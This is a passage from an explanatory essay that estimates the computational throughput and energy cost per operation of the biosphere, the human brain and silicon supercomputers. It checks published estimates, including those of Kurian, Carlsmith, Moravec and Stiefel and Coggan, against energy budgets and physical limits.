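He rounds this to 10^41 and presents it as an upper bound. For comparison, he estimates that the nerve cells of all animals perform about 10^25 operations per second. He assumes that animals contain 2 billion tonnes of carbon, with 1 percent of it in their brains, and that each nerve cell contains a billionth of a gram of carbon and fires a thousand times a second.

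Kurian's group and its collaborators report experimental support for the optical effect in *Ultraviolet superradiance from mega-networks of tryptophan in biological architectures* (2023). By Kurian's account, they measured the fluorescence quantum yield (the share of absorbed photons re-emitted as light) of proteins in water at room temperature and found clear signs of the enhancement that superradiance should produce.

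The step from this effect to computing is a conjecture. The rate of 10^13 per second comes from the lifetimes of the excited states, which the group calculated and probed with very fast optical measurements. These lifetimes show how quickly a fibre can change state, but Kurian describes no experiment in which a fibre stored a bit or performed a logical step.

He counts the changes as operations because he assumes that every physical system computes. He compares their rate with the limit set by the Margolus–Levitin theorem, which gives the shortest time in which a system with a given energy can change into a completely distinguishable state. For these ultraviolet photons, which carry 4.4 electronvolts (7.0 × 10^-19 joules), the limit is roughly 10^15 changes per second, and the fibres come within a factor of 100 of it.

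However, the theorem applies to any matter, whether or not anything useful happens in it. Molecules in liquid water jostle one another very roughly 10^13 times a second. If each jostle counted as an operation, a few hundred litres of water would equal Kurian's total for all life on Earth. Kempes and colleagues avoid this result by requiring operations to be reliable and repeatable, and nobody has shown that the flashes in protein fibres meet that requirement.

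Kurian addresses the common objection that heat destroys shared quantum states in warm, wet cells. He replies that an ultraviolet photon carries far more energy than the random thermal motion around it (about 165 times as much at body temperature). This is a good reason to think that heat will not excite the fibres, but it does not show that a shared state stays intact once it exists. The fluorescence results do suggest that some sharing survives.

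The fibres also need ultraviolet photons. As a source, Kurian points to the light that metabolism produces inside cells, which he describes as ultraweak. He calculates that a human brain running at the maximum rate would use up to 10^5 watts, whereas a real brain uses about 20. He calls this physically sustainable because it would use up only 0.1 percent of the brain's mass-energy (E = mc^2) in 30 years. But animals get their energy from food and cannot convert their own mass into light. The brain calculation is also more modest than the total for all life, because it assigns 10^13 operations per second to the whole bundle of fibres in a nerve cell, while the total assigns that rate to each fibre.

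### The energy check

One way to test a total is to compare the power it would need with the energy available to life. At two ATP equivalents per RNA nucleotide, the potential transcription rate of Landenmark and colleagues would require

1.6 × 10^39 per second × 2 × 7.92 × 10^-20 J = 2.5 × 10^20 watts

This is about 5,000 times the usable sunlight that Kempes and colleagues allow. Spacing the enzymes realistically would lower it to 7 × 10^18 watts, still 140 times that limit. Even if copying each nucleotide used only the Landauer minimum energy, the original figure would require 9 × 10^18 watts, which also exceeds the limit.

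Life captures much less than the usable sunlight. According to *The metabolic rate of the biosphere and its components* (Hoehler, Mankel and colleagues, 2023), photosynthesis captures about 2,800 terawatts (2.8 × 10^15 watts) of light, or about 3 percent of the sunlight at the Earth's surface. Organisms store about a tenth of the captured energy in carbon compounds and later release about 280 terawatts by respiration. Plants and other photosynthetic organisms account for 170 terawatts of this, and the organisms that feed on them for 110. Chemical energy from rocks and hot springs could add at most 0.035 terawatts, which is far too little to make up the difference.

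The table applies the same check to each total. It uses the previous section's energy figures for copying DNA (12 ATP equivalents) and building protein (four), and assumes one ultraviolet photon per operation for Kurian's fibres.

| Estimate | Operations per second | Power needed (W) | Compared with light captured by photosynthesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laughlin, base pairs copied | 3 × 10^28 | 3 × 10^10 | 0.001% |
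| Kempes and colleagues, nucleotides copied | 2.5 × 10^29 | 2.4 × 10^11 | 0.009% |
| Kempes and colleagues, amino acids, slow growth | 1.9 × 10^30 | 5.9 × 10^11 | 0.02% |
| Kempes and colleagues, amino acids, maximum growth | 10^36 to 10^40 | 3 × 10^17 to 3 × 10^21 | 110 to 1.1 million times |
| Landenmark and colleagues, all DNA transcribed | 1.6 × 10^39 | 2.5 × 10^20 | 90,000 times |
| Kurian, light emission | 10^41 | 7 × 10^22 | 25 million times |

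Kurian notes that logically reversible operations need not dissipate energy, so he might object to the last row. But his rate of 10^13 per second describes how fast the fibres emit light. Each emission uses up a photon, which must be replaced before the fibre can repeat the operation. Some photons might pass from one fibre to the next, but they would have to do so millions of times without loss to close the gap.

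The check also sets upper limits on throughput. If organisms put all 280 terawatts of respiration into one process, each second they could transcribe about 2 × 10^33 nucleotides, add 9 × 10^32 amino acids to proteins, or copy 3 × 10^32 nucleotides of DNA. Using captured light directly could raise these figures at most tenfold. Landenmark and colleagues' cautious claim in their abstract, more than 10^24 NOPS, is well below these limits, but their figure for potential throughput is about a million times above them.

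### An estimate from turnover

The low totals pass the energy check by such a wide margin that the check is weak evidence of their accuracy. A better test is to calculate how much living matter cells produce each year. Hoehler and colleagues give the biomass of the main groups of organisms and the rate at which each group renews its carbon. The ocean's photosynthetic organisms, mostly microscopic, have a rate of 88 per year, meaning they produce 88 times their own mass annually. For the other groups below, Hoehler and colleagues inferred the rate from energy use. The last column is the product of the two before it.

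| Group | Carbon (billion tonnes) | Turnover per year | New carbon per year (billion tonnes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photosynthetic organisms in the ocean | 0.53 | 88 | 47 |
| Consumers in ocean water | 5 | 8.5 | 43 |
| Soil organisms | 20 | 2.3 | 46 |
| Top 10 cm of the seabed | 2.3 | 1.0 | 2 |
| Deeper seabed | 4.1 | 0.01 | 0.04 |

Together these groups produce about 137 billion tonnes of carbon in new biomass a year. Cell counts are a poor guide to throughput. The deep seabed, for example, holds nearly eight times as much living carbon as the ocean's photosynthetic organisms but produces about a thousandth as much new biomass.

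If DNA makes up 3 percent of the new carbon, as in the cross-check by Landenmark and colleagues, cells copy about 1.3 × 10^29 base pairs per second, which is between Laughlin's estimate and that of Kempes and colleagues. If half of the carbon is in protein, with about five carbon atoms per amino acid, cells add about 2 × 10^31 amino acids per second. That is ten times the figure from Kempes and colleagues, which suggests that theirs was too low. Adding amino acids at this rate would take about 7 terawatts, or 2.5 percent of the energy from respiration.

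The same figure gives an estimate of the transcription rate. If each amino acid requires three nucleotides of mRNA and each mRNA is translated ten times, cells transcribe about 7 × 10^30 nucleotides of mRNA per second. Ribosomal RNA adds to this total but is unlikely to change its order of magnitude. The estimate is more than 200 million times smaller than the potential rate calculated by Landenmark and colleagues.

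These estimates are rough. The DNA figure may be too high, because some turnover replaces damaged molecules in a living cell, which requires new protein but no new genome. The table also omits land plants, but their growth is mostly cellulose and wood, which contain little DNA or protein. Neither problem is likely to change the totals by more than a factor of ten.

The totals that fit both the energy supply and the growth of living things are therefore about 10^29 nucleotides copied and 10^30 to 10^31 amino acids added per second. These totals cover only the copying of genetic information, and leave out metabolic regulation, chemical signals between microbes and everything nervous systems do.

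## How many operations a brain performs and what each one costs

The estimates for the biosphere leave out nervous systems, which writers compare with computers more often than any other part of biology. Carlsmith finds it plausible that 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s would be enough to match everything a human brain can do, given the right software. A brain runs on about 20 watts, so this range is equivalent to between 5 × 10^11 and 5 × 10^15 FLOPs per joule. Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts but warns that neuroscience has no consensus on the question. The main ways to estimate the figure are to model the brain's mechanisms, scale up from a part whose function is known, derive a limit from energy use, or measure communication within the brain.

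### Counting spikes at synapses

The human brain contains about 86 billion nerve cells, or neurons. Each maintains a voltage across its outer membrane by pumping ions (charged atoms) in and out. Signals from other neurons push this voltage up or down. If it rises from its resting level of about −70 millivolts to about −55, channels in the membrane open, ions rush through, and the neuron fires a brief electrical pulse called a spike. The spike travels along a fibre to the synapses, where it can release chemicals that change the voltage of the next neuron. The expected size of this change is the synaptic weight.

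The most common estimate of throughput multiplies three numbers:

throughput = synapses × spikes per second at each synapse × FLOPs per spike

Most counts put the number of synapses in the brain between 10^14 and 10^15. The firing rate is harder to establish. Some neurons can fire more than 100 times a second, and several older estimates assumed an average of 100. But spikes take energy, and in 2003 Peter Lennie calculated that the energy supply limits neurons in the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, to an average of only 0.16 spikes per second. At an average of 1.8, the cortex would use more energy than the whole brain normally does. Electrode recordings often show higher rates, partly because they tend to pick up the most active cells. By one estimate, more than 90 percent of the neurons in a cat's primary visual cortex may be nearly silent.

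Carlsmith uses an average firing rate of 0.1 to 1 spike per second per neuron. With 10^14 synapses and the lower rate, 10^14 × 0.1 = 10^13 spikes arrive at synapses each second. With 10^15 synapses and the higher rate, the total is 10^15 × 1 = 10^15.

The simplest assumption is that each arriving spike counts as one FLOP, because it adds the synaptic weight to the next neuron's voltage. This addition doesn't have to be very precise. One study found that a synapse stores at least 4.7 bits, enough to distinguish about 26 strengths, and Carlsmith guesses that 8-bit arithmetic would be adequate, compared with the 32 bits of a standard FLOP.

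His upper figure is 100 FLOPs per spike. This covers the engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar's estimate of 40 FLOPs for the way a synapse's effect rises and fades over 20 milliseconds, and leaves a margin for other complications. At 1 to 100 FLOPs per spike, the range for synapses is 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s.

Earlier estimates of this type range from about 10^12 to 10^17 operations per second. Their rough agreement is weak evidence that they are correct, because nearly all of them use the same formula and would share any error in it. They differ mainly in the values used for the synapse count and the firing rate.

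### Firing, dendrites and learning

A neuron also has to combine its inputs and either fire or stay silent. Simulating this step can take roughly as many operations as simulating the synapses, even though the brain has at least a thousand synapses for every neuron. This is because a simulation may need to update every neuron a thousand times a second or more, even when few spikes arrive. The number of operations depends on how detailed the model of each neuron is.

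| Model of one neuron | FLOPs per update | Updates per second | FLOP/s for 10^11 neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple unit, as in artificial neural networks | 1 | 100 | 10^13 |
| Izhikevich model | 13 | 1,000 | 1.3 × 10^15 |
| Hodgkin–Huxley model | 120 | 10,000 | 1.2 × 10^17 |
| Seven-layer network imitating a cortical neuron | 1.8 × 10^7 | 1,000 | 1.8 × 10^21 |

The Hodgkin–Huxley model is a classic set of equations for the flow of ions through a neuron's membrane. Eugene Izhikevich's model has only two equations, but he argues that it can reproduce the same firing patterns. Carlsmith believes that a Hodgkin–Huxley model of every neuron would be more detailed than necessary, and he uses it as his upper figure. Simpler models have predicted the spikes of real neurons fairly well in some experiments. But many of these experiments injected current directly into the cell body, bypassing the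 dendrites, the branching fibres that receive most of a neuron's signals.

Dendrites are probably the largest source of uncertainty about firing. They can combine nearby signals in complex ways and produce their own spikes, but the simplest models treat them as wires. In one set of recordings from live animals, dendrites produced five to ten times as many spikes as cell bodies.

Beniaguev and colleagues (2020) trained artificial neural networks to predict, millisecond by millisecond, the output of a detailed computer model of one cortical neuron. The seven-layer network in the table succeeded, using about 9 million multiply-and-add steps per millisecond, or roughly 2 × 10^10 FLOP/s. When the researchers removed the electrical effects of NMDA receptors from the neuron model, a much smaller network with one hidden layer was enough.

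Carlsmith gives this result limited weight. Beniaguev and colleagues expect that a smaller network could make the same predictions, and the brain may not depend on the exact timing that theirs reproduces. Predicting a system can also take far more computation than the system can perform. For example, forecasters need a supercomputer to predict a hurricane, but they could not run their software on the hurricane. Beniaguev and colleagues proposed trying to teach a single living neuron to recognise handwritten digits. This is a good test, because success would make the case for high estimates much stronger.

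Dario Amodei, who advised on Carlsmith's report, argued that the shape of dendrites limits how much computation they can add. Their branches merge on the way to the cell body, so the number of places where signals combine cannot exceed the number of inputs. Suppose a neuron adds up 1,000 inputs at 1 FLOP each, then applies one non-linear step, such as a threshold, at 10 FLOPs, for a total of 1,010 FLOPs. If the inputs are divided among ten branches, each with its own non-linear step, the total rises only to 1,120. Even with one such step for every input, it would rise about elevenfold.

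This argument works if the model processes all 1,000 inputs at every update, but it is weaker if the model counts only synapses that have just received a spike, as the main estimate does. With 1,000 synapses and one spike per second at each, a neuron receives one spike per millisecond on average, and the simple model needs only about 11 FLOPs per millisecond. Adding 100 branches and recalculating each one every millisecond would raise this to about 1,100, so dendrites could increase the computation a hundredfold despite their tree shape. Even so, moderately complex dendrites still fit at the top of Carlsmith's range, because 10^11 neurons would need 1.1 × 10^17 FLOP/s, about the same as the Hodgkin–Huxley figure.

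A complete estimate must also include learning, which changes synaptic weights and the connections themselves. Carlsmith allows up to 100 FLOPs per spike for it. Many of these changes are slow. In adult mice, only 3 to 5 percent of the spines on dendrites disappeared and formed over two weeks. The usual method of training artificial networks also takes only about twice as much computation per step as running them. But nobody knows what learning method the brain uses. If each synapse needed an update every millisecond, with or without a spike, the estimate would be at least 10^17 to 10^18 FLOP/s.

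Other kinds of signalling probably add less. The brain has about as many non-neuronal cells as neurons, and some of them help process information, but by one estimate each uses only about 3 percent as much energy as a neuron. Neurons also release larger signalling molecules called neuropeptides, but releasing a single packet may take about 400 spikes.

The whole approach could also overestimate the brain's computing capacity. Carlsmith illustrates this with Nvidia's V100 chip, which has about 2 × 10^10 transistors and runs at about 10^9 clock cycles per second. Someone who did not understand the chip might count one FLOP per transistor per cycle and estimate 2 × 10^19 FLOP/s. Its actual capacity is about 10^14 FLOP/s, 200,000 times less. Groups of neurons may similarly work together on one operation. In local networks of thousands of neurons, about ten variables can describe most of the activity,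 which suggests that many cells carry overlapping information.

### Scaling up from the retina

Another method is to take a part of the brain whose job engineers understand, estimate how much computation a machine needs for the same job, and scale the result up to the whole brain. This avoids the question of which biological details matter. Hans Moravec used the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. About 100 million of its cells detect light, and about a million fibres carry its output to the brain.

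Moravec treated the retina as a device for detecting edges and motion. In his experience with robot vision, detecting one edge or movement took about 100 calculations. He assumed that the retina does this ten times a second for the patch of the image belonging to each fibre, since people cannot tell individual images apart at much higher rates:

10^6 fibres × 100 calculations × 10 per second = 10^9 calculations per second

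Hans Moravec estimated that the brain weighs about 75,000 times as much as the retina. He rounded this ratio to 100,000 and multiplied it by his estimate of 10^9 calculations per second for the retina, which gave 10^14 for the whole brain. He based his forecasts of when computers would match the brain on this figure.

The retina does more than Moravec assumed. It anticipates the path of moving objects, signals when an expected flash fails to appear, adapts to light levels and suppresses vision during rapid eye movements. Newer models trained to predict the spikes that the retina sends to the brain need far more computation than he estimated. Carlsmith estimates about 10^7 FLOP/s per output cell for a network trained on salamander retinas, and 10^8 for one trained on primate retinas. With a million output cells, modeling a whole retina would take 10^13 or 10^14 FLOP/s.

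Scaling up adds more uncertainty, because the retina makes up a different share of the brain's mass, neurons, synapses and energy use.

| Basis for scaling | Brain ÷ retina | From Moravec's estimate | From the salamander network | From the primate network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mass or volume | 4 × 10^3 to 10^5 | 4 × 10^12 to 10^14 | 4 × 10^16 to 10^18 | 4 × 10^17 to 10^19 |
| Neurons | 10^3 to 10^4 | 10^12 to 10^13 | 10^16 to 10^17 | 10^17 to 10^18 |
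| Synapses | 10^5 to 10^6 | 10^14 to 10^15 | 10^18 to 10^19 | 10^19 to 10^20 |
| Energy use | 4 × 10^3 | 4 × 10^12 | 4 × 10^16 | 4 × 10^17 |

Even the mass ratio is uncertain, because Moravec put the retina at 0.02 grams, while Sarpeshkar calculated 0.4 grams from its area and thickness. The network figures are also uncertain, because they depend on how many cells share the calculation. The salamander network uses about 20 billion FLOPs to predict one cell for one second, but hardly more to predict many cells at once, because they share most of the calculation. Carlsmith's figure of 10^7 FLOP/s per cell assumes that 2,500 cells share it. Using the 5 to 15 cells of a typical experiment instead gives about 2 × 10^9 FLOP/s per cell, 200 times as much.

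The estimates differ mainly because they measure different things. Moravec estimated how much computation a program needs to detect edges and motion. The newer models reproduce the exact output of living cells, including details that may not matter for vision. Moravec's estimate is more relevant to predicting when a computer could do the brain's work, but he left out part of that work.

The retina may also be unrepresentative of the brain. It is specialised for one set of tasks, changes less with experience, and passes signals almost entirely in one direction, whereas the cortex has many feedback loops. Moravec argued that because vision is so important, evolution probably packed more computation into the retina than into average brain tissue. If so, scaling up by mass would overestimate the brain's computation.

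Estimates from other regions fall near the middle of Carlsmith's range. Ray Kurzweil, for example, cited a simulation of part of the cerebellum, a region at the back of the brain that helps control movement. The simulation needed 10^8 calculations per second for 10^4 neurons, or 10^4 per neuron. At that rate, a brain with 10^11 neurons would need 10^15 calculations per second. Carlsmith trusts this method less than counting spikes, because researchers rarely know everything that a brain region does.

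### Limits from energy

The brain's power supply limits how many operations it can perform. In 1989 Ralph Merkle, a computer scientist, estimated the energy needed to send a spike a given distance and the number of synapses it would reach on the way. He concluded that the brain could perform about 2 × 10^15 synaptic operations per second. Two other methods gave him figures up to four orders of magnitude apart. Counting synapses gave 10^16, and scaling up from the retina gave 10^12 to 10^14.

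The Landauer bound gives a more general limit. Anders Sandberg, who writes on brain emulation, divided 20 watts by 1.3 × 10^-21 joules and calculated that the brain can perform at most 1.6 × 10^22 irreversible operations per second. His value for the bound is too low. At body temperature, 310 kelvin, kT ln 2 is 2.97 × 10^-21 joules, so the correct limit is 6.7 × 10^21 bits erased per second.

This limit makes it unlikely that neurons literally perform the arithmetic of the seven-layer network. At 2 × 10^21 FLOP/s, erasing one bit per FLOP would take 6 watts, and erasing four bits per FLOP would take more power than the brain uses. A 32-bit multiplication turns 64 bits of input into 32 bits of output, so it discards about 32 bits unless the circuit keeps the inputs.

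However, the limit does not prove that a computer could do the brain's work with fewer FLOPs, because a physical process that erases few bits might still take a lot of arithmetic to reproduce. Carlsmith accepts that the method is not conclusive, but he puts the chance that matching the brain requires more than 10^21 FLOP/s below 10 percent. He thinks it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s is enough.

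The computation needed to simulate the brain's biology can easily exceed the limit. The neuroscientist Henry Markram estimated that simulating all of a brain's molecules in real time would take about 4 × 10^29 FLOP/s, and Sandberg and the philosopher Nick Bostrom give a figure of 10^43 for simulating the random behaviour of single molecules. These figures measure the work of simulating matter, so they would be similar for any object of similar size, temperature and water content.

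*A Hard Energy Use Limit of Artificial Superintelligence* (Stiefel and Coggan, 2023) compares brains and computers using a simulation from the Blue Brain Project, a Swiss effort to reconstruct a mouse brain in biological detail. The project's supercomputer drew 270 kilowatts for more than eight hours to simulate one second of activity in 10 million neurons. Simulating 10^11 neurons the same way would take 2.7 gigawatts for eight hours, or 7.8 × 10^13 joules. A human brain uses 12 to 20 joules in that second, so it is 4 to 6.5 trillion times more efficient on this measure.

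The paper's own ratio is 2.7 × 10^14, about 40 to 70 times higher. One reason is an arithmetic error. Eight hours per simulated second is 29,000 times slower than real time, but Stiefel and Coggan use 300,000. The larger problem is the choice of task. At the computing rate they report, the simulation would need 4 × 10^23 FLOPs for each second of human brain activity, over a million times the top of Carlsmith's range. Stiefel and Coggan argue that a machine as intelligent as a brain must do as much computation, although they accept that leaving out biological detail might reduce the amount by a factor of a thousand. They have not shown that the brain's abilities depend on so much of the detail.

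### Measuring communication

AI Impacts estimated the brain's throughput by measuring communication. It used traversed edges per second (TEPS), a rating for some supercomputers that counts the links a machine can follow each second while searching a large network of connected points. AI Impacts treated each synapse as a link and each spike crossing it as one traversal, and estimated that the brain runs at 1.8 × 10^13 to 6.4 × 10^14 TEPS.

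It then looked at a small number of computers and found about 1.7 billion TEPS for every trillion FLOP/s, or 590 FLOP/s per TEPS. If the brain had the same ratio, its throughput would be about 10^16 to 4 × 10^17 FLOP/s. (Carlsmith gives the upper end as 3 × 10^17.)

This estimate starts from the same count of spikes at synapses, so it isn't an independent check. AI Impacts puts the number of synapses at 1.8 to 3.2 × 10^14 and the firing rate at 0.1 to 2 spikes per second, and multiplying these produces exactly its TEPS range. Only the factor of 590 makes the final estimate higher than one FLOP per spike would give. That factor reflects how engineers divide a supercomputer's resources between arithmetic and communication, and brains may divide theirs quite differently.

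### The brain's energy budget

Estimates of the brain's power use vary less than estimates of how many operations it performs per second. The usual figure for power is 20 watts, but some writers use 12, and Stiefel and Coggan use both in the same paper. How much of this power goes to computation depends on which of the brain's processes are counted as computation.

Lennie estimates that the human cortex uses 13 percent of its energy on spikes and another 13 percent on pumping back the ions that spikes let through. Keeping neurons at their resting voltage takes 28 percent, and doing the same for non-neuronal cells takes 10 percent. Much of the cortex's energy use therefore does not depend on how many signals its cells send.

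David Attwell and Simon Laughlin's 2001 energy budget for the rodent brain is quite different from Lennie's. They attributed 47 percent of the energy for signalling to spikes, 34 percent to the effects of signals on receiving neurons and only 13 percent to resting voltages. One reason for the difference is that they assumed an average of four spikes per second, 25 times Lennie's rate for the human cortex, and a brain that fires more often spends a larger share of its energy on spikes. Another is that their percentages exclude energy not used for signalling.

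In 2021, William Levy and Victoria Calvert defined computation in the human cortex more narrowly, as the way a neuron combines its inputs. They separated this from communication, which includes sending spikes along fibres and releasing chemicals at synapses. They estimated that computation uses 0.1 watts and communication uses 3.5 watts, 35 times as much. Stiefel and Coggan similarly say that the brain's computation uses less than 12 watts, because some of that power builds and maintains the tissue.

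The brain looks much more efficient when less of its power use is counted. At 20 watts and 10^15 FLOP/s, it achieves 5 × 10^13 FLOP per joule. Counting only the 0.1 watts the cortex uses for computation would raise this to 10^16, although the comparison is rough because the cortex does only part of the brain's work. The 20-watt figure is safer for comparisons with silicon, since a computer's power use also includes moving data and keeping idle circuits ready.

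The table uses the brain's full 20 watts. The last two columns compare the energy per FLOP with the energy in one ATP molecule and with the Landauer bound for erasing one bit at body temperature.

| Throughput (FLOP/s) | FLOP per joule | Joules per FLOP | ATP per FLOP | Multiple of the Landauer bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | 5 × 10^11 | 2 × 10^-12 | 25 million | 670 million |
| 10^15 | 5 × 10^13 | 2 × 10^-14 | 250,000 | 6.7 million |
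| 10^17 | 5 × 10^15 | 2 × 10^-16 | 2,500 | 67,000 |
| 10^21 | 5 × 10^19 | 2 × 10^-20 | 0.25 | 6.7 |

Assuming 12 watts would lower the joules per FLOP by 40 percent, which is small compared with the ten-thousandfold range in throughput estimates. Almost all the uncertainty about the brain's efficiency therefore comes from not knowing how much computation it does. The highest estimates are also physically demanding. A brain performing 10^21 FLOP/s, as in the last row, would have to complete four FLOPs with the energy of a single ATP molecule.

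### Whether the brain is near a physical optimum

Nerve cells seem to use far more energy than physics requires. In 1998 Simon Laughlin and colleagues studied cells in the blowfly's eye and estimated that transmitting one bit took about 10^4 ATP molecules at a synapse and 10^6 to 10^7 in other parts of the signalling path. They concluded that synapses and cells use 10^5 to 10^8 times the thermodynamic minimum, which they took to be roughly kT per bit. These estimates seem to contradict some writers' belief that evolution has brought the brain close to the most efficient computer that physics permits. If those writers are right, silicon could match the brain's energy per operation but not greatly improve on it.

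Jacob Cannell, who writes about AI and computing hardware, is a prominent defender of the view that biology is near the optimum. He distinguishes the efficiency of basic components from the efficiency of the circuit they form. One circuit might use 100,000 logic gates to add two numbers, while another uses 100 million to add the same two. The second would waste energy even if every gate were perfectly efficient, so high total energy use does not prove that the components are inefficient.

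He also argues that the Landauer bound is the wrong minimum for practical components, because it applies to a bit that switches extremely slowly or unreliably. A more realistic figure is about 10^-19 joules per bit. If an energy barrier E separates the two states of a bit, random thermal motion carries the bit over it with a probability of about e^(−E/kT) at each attempt. At body temperature, 10^-19 joules is 23 kT, so the probability is about one in 15 billion.

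Cannell also bases his case on the efficiency of cells. Copying and translating genetic information takes energy within one or two orders of magnitude of the minimum, and the physicist Jeremy England calculated that a dividing *E. coli* bacterium gives off less than six times the minimum heat possible for its growth rate and durability. Cannell adds that apparent flaws in biology often turn out to be good designs. One example is the retina, whose light-sensitive cells lie behind layers of other cells, which he considers the optimal arrangement.

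Critics answer that even the best cellular processes leave room for improvement, since splitting one ATP releases nearly 30 times the Landauer bound. They suspect that researchers are more likely to publish examples of remarkable efficiency than of waste. They add that a cell optimised for reproducing itself need not be optimal for any human purpose, and that reversible computers could in principle avoid the energy loss from erasing bits. Cannell considers such computers impractical in a warm, cell-sized environment.

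The evidence from cells does not settle the question for brains. Adding an amino acid takes four ATP, whereas sending a bit through a synapse takes thousands, because the signal consists of large numbers of ions and molecules that the cell must then pump back or recycle. The energy per bit that Laughlin and colleagues found is still thousands to millions of times above Cannell's stricter minimum. That minimum may be too strict for the brain, which tolerates very unreliable synapses and so may not need bits that fail only once in 15 billion attempts. Carlsmith notes that a spike's chance of releasing any chemical at a given site ranges from less than 10 percent to more than 90 percent.

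A better argument for optimality concerns communication. If most of the brain's energy goes to sending signals over a distance, as Levy and Calvert found, then its energy use should be compared with the minimum needed to move a bit rather than to erase one. Moving a bit a long way through salty water and fatty membrane probably takes far more than kT. But thermodynamics sets no fixed minimum energy for moving information. The minimum depends on the material, so a fibre made of something else could carry the same signal with less energy.

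Evolution had a limited range of materials to work with, and Carlsmith lists several other constraints. A brain has to grow from a single cell using instructions in a fairly small genome, fit inside a skull, and repair itself. Its components are slow, and evolution can only modify existing designs. A brain could be close to the best that living cells can achieve under these conditions and still use millions of times more energy than the physical minimum.

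## The energy cost of an operation in silicon and the gap to biology

An operation in silicon can take as little as 2 × 10^-17 joules, for one transistor switching, or more than 10^-9 joules, for one step of some scientific calculations on a supercomputer. Depending on which figure a writer uses, silicon can appear millions of times less efficient than a ribosome or slightly more efficient than the human brain.

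### From one transistor to a multiplication

A transistor is an electrical switch that turns on or off when charge collects on a terminal called the gate. The gate and the wires attached to it hold a certain charge per volt, known as their capacitance, C. Charging them to a voltage V stores an energy of ½CV² and loses the same amount as heat on the way. When they discharge, the stored energy becomes heat too. Each switch, in either direction, therefore uses

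energy per switch = ½CV²

Typical values for a recent chip, roughly 10^-16 farads and 0.7 volts, give 2.5 × 10^-17 joules, about 8,500 times the Landauer bound. Only about 440 electrons move. Kurian's figure of billions of electrons for silicon computers to register one bit seems to include all the electrons that stay bound in the material.

*Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (2023) divides the energy of a FLOP into three parts: switching transistors, charging the wires between them, and leakage, the small current that flows through transistors even when they are off. Charging the wires can take more energy than switching the transistors they connect. One millimetre of wire on a chip has a capacitance of about 2 × 10^-13 farads, 2,000 times the value above, so sending a bit that far takes about 5 × 10^-14 joules.

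A multiplication requires transistors to switch many times. Chips multiply binary numbers much as people do long multiplication, by multiplying every digit of one number by every digit of the other and adding up the results. A standard 32-bit floating-point number has 24 significant binary digits, so one multiplication involves 24 × 24 = 576 single-digit products. On a recent chip, the whole multiplication uses roughly 10^-12 joules, the same energy as switching a transistor 40,000 times.

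Fetching a number from memory can take far more energy than multiplying it. Reading a bit from the memory chips beside a processor uses around 5 × 10^-12 joules, so a 32-bit number takes 1.6 × 10^-10 joules, 160 times as much as the multiplication. Engineers therefore try to use each number many times once the processor has it. Multiplying two square tables of numbers, each with n rows and n columns, requires about 2n³ FLOPs but has only 2n² input numbers, and each input is used in n multiplications. Most of the computation in AI systems is of this kind, which is one reason they use so little energy per FLOP.

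### AI chips and numerical precision

The other reason is that AI chips work with short numbers. Multiplying two numbers involves multiplying every digit of one by every digit of the other, so the work grows roughly with the square of the number of digits. A 64-bit floating-point number has 53 significant binary digits, so a multiplication takes 2,809 single-digit products, compared with 16 for a common 8-bit format that has four significant digits.

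Lux, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, shows how the energy per operation depends on numerical precision. It contains over 4,000 of AMD's MI355X chips. According to Tom's Hardware's *AMD grabs over 40% of new TOP500 list for supercomputers* (2026), it can perform 3.17 × 10^17 FLOP/s at 64-bit precision, 2 × 10^19 at 8-bit and 4 × 10^19 at 4-bit. AMD rates each chip at up to 1,400 watts, or about 5.6 megawatts for 4,000 chips. Counting only the chips, a 64-bit FLOP takes 1.8 × 10^-11 joules at full speed, an 8-bit FLOP 2.8 × 10^-13 and a 4-bit FLOP 1.4 × 10^-13. The same hardware therefore looks 126 times more efficient at 4-bit precision than at 64-bit.

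A figure for energy per FLOP means little unless it states the precision. Weather models and nuclear simulations usually need 64-bit numbers because small rounding errors build up over many steps. AI systems, and probably the brain, tolerate much larger errors. Carlsmith guesses that 8 bits would be enough for a synapse, so the 8-bit figure is fairer for comparisons with brains.

### Peak and achieved efficiency

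These figures for Lux assume that every arithmetic unit is busy all the time. The Green500, a ranking of supercomputers by energy efficiency, uses measured performance instead. Each machine runs HPL, a test that solves a very large set of linear equations with 64-bit numbers, and is scored by the FLOP/s it achieves per watt. TOP500's *Highlights* (2026) ranks KAIROS, a small machine in Toulouse, first with 73.28 billion FLOP/s per watt. ITPro's *The AI data center boom is sapping the strength of the Top500* (2026) reports that it kept its lead in November. KAIROS's score is equivalent to 1.36 × 10^-11 joules per FLOP.

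The table compares KAIROS with Tianhe-2, a Chinese machine from 2013, and with four of the five fastest machines. Tom's Hardware's *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown* (2026) gives the speed and power of those four.

| Machine | FLOP/s on HPL | Power (MW) | Joules per 64-bit FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| KAIROS | 3.05 × 10^15 | 0.042 | 1.36 × 10^-11 |
| JUPITER Booster | 1.0 × 10^18 | 15.79 | 1.6 × 10^-11 |
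| El Capitan | 1.81 × 10^18 | 29.69 | 1.6 × 10^-11 |
| LineShine | 2.20 × 10^18 | 42.22 | 1.9 × 10^-11 |
| Aurora | 1.01 × 10^18 | 38.70 | 3.8 × 10^-11 |
| Tianhe-2 (2013) | 3.38 × 10^16 | 17.8 | 5.3 × 10^-10 |

KAIROS leads partly because it is small, as efficiency tends to fall slightly when machines of the same design get larger. But El Capitan draws about 700 times as much power and uses only a fifth more energy per FLOP.

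HPL is an easy test because it reuses each number many times. Lux reached 2.2 × 10^17 FLOP/s on it, according to The Vanguard USA's *ORNL's Lux Supercomputer Debuts at No. 14 on the Top500* (2026), or 70 percent of its 64-bit peak. Another benchmark, HPCG, is closer to many scientific simulations. It works with tables that are mostly zeros, so the machine uses each number only once or twice before fetching another. El Capitan reaches 17.41 × 10^15 FLOP/s on HPCG, according to insideHPC's *TOP500* (2025), or 1 percent of its HPL speed. If it draws the same power in both tests, each FLOP on HPCG takes 1.7 × 10^-9 joules, about three times as much as Tianhe-2 used on HPL. The true figure is probably somewhat lower, because idle arithmetic units draw less power than busy ones.

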